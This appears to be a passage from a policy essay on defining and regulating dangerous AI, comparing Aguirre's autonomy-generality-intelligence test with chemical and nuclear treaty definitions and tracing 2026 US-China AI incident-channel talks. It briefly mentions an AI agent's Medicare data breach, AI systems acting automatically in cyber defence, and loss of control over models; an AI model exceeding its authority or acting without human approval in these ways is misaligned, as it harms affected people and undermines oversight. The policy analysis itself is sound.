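In *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be very good at it, but it does nothing else and doesn't act by itself. A self-driving car acts by itself, but only on roads. The chatbots of 2023 were general and fairly intelligent but did little without a person prompting them. Aguirre would regulate systems more tightly the more of these properties they combine, and make developers strictly liable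 for harm from those with all three. He would leave narrow tools largely unregulated.

He adds two limits on compute, 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 operations a second for running a model. The second limit, about the full speed of 100,000 H100 chips, addresses the extra inference compute that training thresholds miss.

Aguirre's test rightly exempts the large video generator that a compute threshold covers, because a video generator does not make plans. But there are no agreed scales for the three properties, and autonomy depends partly on how people set a model up. The businesses in the example might have the model draft replies for an employee to approve, while the researchers let it work alone for days, so the same file would fall on both sides of the line. A regulator could avoid this by judging every model by its most autonomous possible set-up, but the rule would then cover the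 customer-service copies again.

This boundary has also become harder to adopt since Aguirre published the essay. Commercial AI was still weak at working alone then, so most of the market fell short of his line. Leading companies now sell agents that often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the Pentagon's staff have set up hundreds of thousands of agents. The line was meant to leave ordinary commerce alone, but some of the industry's main products now cross it. Aguirre could fairly reply that he warned about this, and that the danger is the same even though the products have changed. But a government deciding whether to sign would still have much more to give up than in early 2025.

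| Boundary | The company's research | Sales to businesses | The army's copy | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, then a capability test | Covered after testing | Covered, unless the version on sale lacks the ability | Covered, but hard for a rival to check | A smaller model trained on the large one's answers |
| Rules for large developers | Covered before training starts | Covered through the seller | Covered only if the seller's duties follow the model | A small company or a secret state laboratory |
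| Autonomy, generality and intelligence | Covered | Depends on the set-up | Depends on the set-up | A narrow tool for designing weapons |

All three boundaries cover the automated research, but none removes dual use within the model. Combining measures means that a rule restricts fewer harmless models, but a rule that covers a model usually covers its harmless uses too.

### Poisons and uranium

Negotiators have written workable definitions for other dual-use materials. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and factories now use large amounts of it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, classes any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas attacks, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

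This definition does not go out of date. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, but using it as a weapon still breaks the treaty. The treaty had always banned Novichok nerve agents as weapons, even though its members added them to the lists only in 2019, a year after the attempted murder of a former Russian spy with one in England.

Inspectors can't see a purpose, so the convention also has three lists, called schedules, with quantities attached.

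| List | Example | Peaceful use | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost none | A state may hold at most one tonne of all such chemicals together, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | A plant that handles more than one tonne a year declares it |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year declares it |

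Nuclear safeguards rely much more on counting. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a "significant quantity" of material has gone missing, roughly what a first bomb might need. That quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors use 3 to 5%, and weapons designers prefer about 90%.

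These figures have a basis in physics. A nuclear explosion needs a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off at least one more, and this requires enough of the right material close together. Uranium enriched to the level most power reactors use cannot explode in any quantity. The 20% line is more arbitrary, since a bomb made from such material would be possible in principle but too heavy to be practical. Most of the work of enrichment is also done before uranium reaches 20%, because natural uranium has about 138 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235, while uranium at 20% has only four. Critics have long argued that a skilled designer needs less than 8 kilograms of plutonium. But the amount needed does not fall threefold every year, as the compute needed for a given AI capability may do.

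Rules on chemicals can be tied to specific molecules. A laboratory can identify sarin from a small sample, and sarin is equally poisonous whoever owns it. A trained model is a file of numbers. Inspectors can check whether two files are identical, but they have to run a model to learn what it can do, and a little more training may change that.

Training compute looks more like uranium because inspectors can add it up, but nobody knows of an amount at which a model suddenly becomes uncontrollable. Nuclear accounting also works because material can't be in two places. If someone steals 25 kilograms of uranium, the inventory is 25 kilograms short, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place. Chips are the part of AI most like uranium in this respect, which is a good argument for counting them, although they are tools for making dangerous models rather than the models themselves.

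Negotiators of an AI treaty could borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's requirement that quantities fit the stated purpose. A defence ministry that says it only analyses photographs should not need 100,000 closely connected chips. The convention also bans chemicals by intended purpose, which is harder to copy for AI because no one intends to lose control of a model. A state that makes sarin shells intends to have a weapon, but a company that loses control of its model was probably trying to sell a product. An AI treaty would therefore have to ban specific activities, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human approval.

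### Cooperating before agreeing on a definition

States have often cooperated on a shared danger without agreeing on where it begins. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl disaster for two days, until Swedish instruments picked up the radiation. Within months, governments had written a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, with no numerical threshold for reporting. A state has to report a release that could cross a border and matter to another country's safety, and it makes the first judgement about whether a release meets that test.

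A notification rule still needs a line, since someone has to decide what counts as an incident. But the line matters less than in a ban, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary phone call rather than the loss of a product. Suppose that, in the simple model of restraint, a state gives up only a thousandth of its ordinary advantage by exchanging warnings. With the original figures (*L* = 100 and *a* = 5), that is 0.005, so the state gains if the warnings reduce the probability of catastrophe by more than one in 20,000.

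Unlike Chernobyl, however, an AI incident releases no radiation for other countries to detect, so a neighbour may have no way to discover what the other side has kept quiet. The Australian government did not hear of the Medicare breach by OpenAI's agent for months, even though Australia is an American ally. Rivals would have to notify each other much sooner than that.

Rivals can also share safety research when it does little to improve the other side's weapons. In the early 1960s American officials let the Soviet Union learn about coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have hit American cities, so the United States lost little by sharing the idea. AI safety research is harder to share, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product and a better military assistant. *In Which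 Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation, because they carry less risk of advancing dangerous capabilities or exposing secrets.

Crisis channels are for the minutes after something has gone wrong. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in a long-running unofficial dialogue. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. He wants a military hotline over which a government could explain that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised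 or still under investigation. Sisson proposes that only humans be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries don't use the term for different amounts of machine autonomy.

A hotline helps only if somebody answers it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that in February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected Chinese spy balloon. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system will talk until the top leadership has chosen a response. That may take days, but the experts' scenarios leave only minutes.

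### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. When Donald Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing two years later, the two governments agreed to talk again. According to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, they signed nothing on guardrails. By July they had announced few details.

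Some former American officials thought talks were worth having anyway. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who said that talking shows Americans where China is going with AI. She also mentioned learning China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Her second point is a mild form of Coe and Vaynman's problem, because a Chinese negotiator who read her remarks would have a good reason to say little.

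In September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and the American side proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry said soon afterwards that the countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials were therefore handling a subject that China assigns to its foreign ministry's arms control department and that the US assigns to no single office.

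On 24 September, the day of his talks with Xi in Washington, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that his officials' actions contrasted with this statement. By the end of the visit, the governments had announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents, and had agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

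White House science adviser Michael Kratsios quickly set a limit on what this might lead to, writing that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Stan also noted that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident.

### All AI becomes "super intelligence"

The U.S. and Chinese governments published nearly identical announcements that name the subject differently, as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. The American text announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text has an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents".

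"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). If Xi did agree, his government did not follow through in English, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency, also has only "AI". An American executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the new term but left the legal definition of AI unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?*

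The label would be a nuisance in a treaty, though it may be harmless in a press release. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that vastly exceeds human abilities, which many of them want to restrict. The administration's "super intelligence" includes even a spam filter. Under that definition, a ban on superintelligence like the one MIRI drafted would forbid the entire industry. Negotiators can write their own definitions, as MIRI did, but they have lost the most convenient word for the most dangerous AI, and the two sides' officials may misunderstand each other until they find another.

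### Minimum guardrails

Bessent was more specific on 10 November, before the leaders' next meeting in Shenzhen. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

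Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), a second-hand account of Trump's interview with NBC, reports him saying that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. The commitment to keep humans involved in military decisions came from the same meeting. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that more than a week later neither side had explained how it would work.

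It is unclear whether the dialogue due by November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as upcoming. The leaders discussed AI two days later, and Bessent had said that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count it. But Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the meeting lasted an hour, and it also covered tariffs, farm exports, Iran and oil shipments, which left little time to compare ways of testing a model. China's commerce ministry announced that a new trade board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Neither government appears to have announced a similar session on AI by early December, which suggests that there wasn't one, although officials may have met privately. Trump and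 Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The public record leaves open:

- what counts as an incident, and whether it includes one that a company has already contained
- who answers the channel, and how quickly
- what the side that receives a warning should do
- what the minimum guardrails are, and which systems they apply to.

The two governments may not worry about the same incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, writes that both fear AI's effect on nuclear decisions, but that China also sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule. A Chinese official might therefore regard a chatbot that spreads forbidden political material as a serious incident, while an American official would not think it worth a call.

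### The objection that this restrains nothing

Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She says they are not arms control, since they don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and nobody enforces or verifies them.

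A critic who worries about loss of control could use this description to object that, if the danger arises while a company trains a model, a channel for reporting accidents does nothing to prevent it, and the news may come too late. Both governments can hold talks like these while still racing at full speed. The talks might even do harm, because leaders who can point to a dialogue face less pressure to negotiate limits. Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen fit this worry. AsiaOne reports that he praised the agreement and, in the same interview, called American laboratories' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

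This seems right as a criticism of treating the talks as a substitute for limits, but it is a weaker argument against holding them. A war that began because one side mistook a malfunctioning AI for an attack would be a separate catastrophe, and a communication channel directly addresses that risk. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, important messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a hotline the next year, while they were still arguing about how many inspections a test ban needed. Few people would call the hotline useless because it did not limit warheads.

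The nuclear hotline had an advantage that an AI channel would lack, because each side could detect a missile launch itself. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the AI channel to claim that a model had acted on its own. The recipient would want evidence, such as records of what the model did and who had instructed it, but the sender would hesitate to share records that also showed how its systems work. Even a warning system that sets no limits may therefore need some of the verification that makes limits so hard to agree on.
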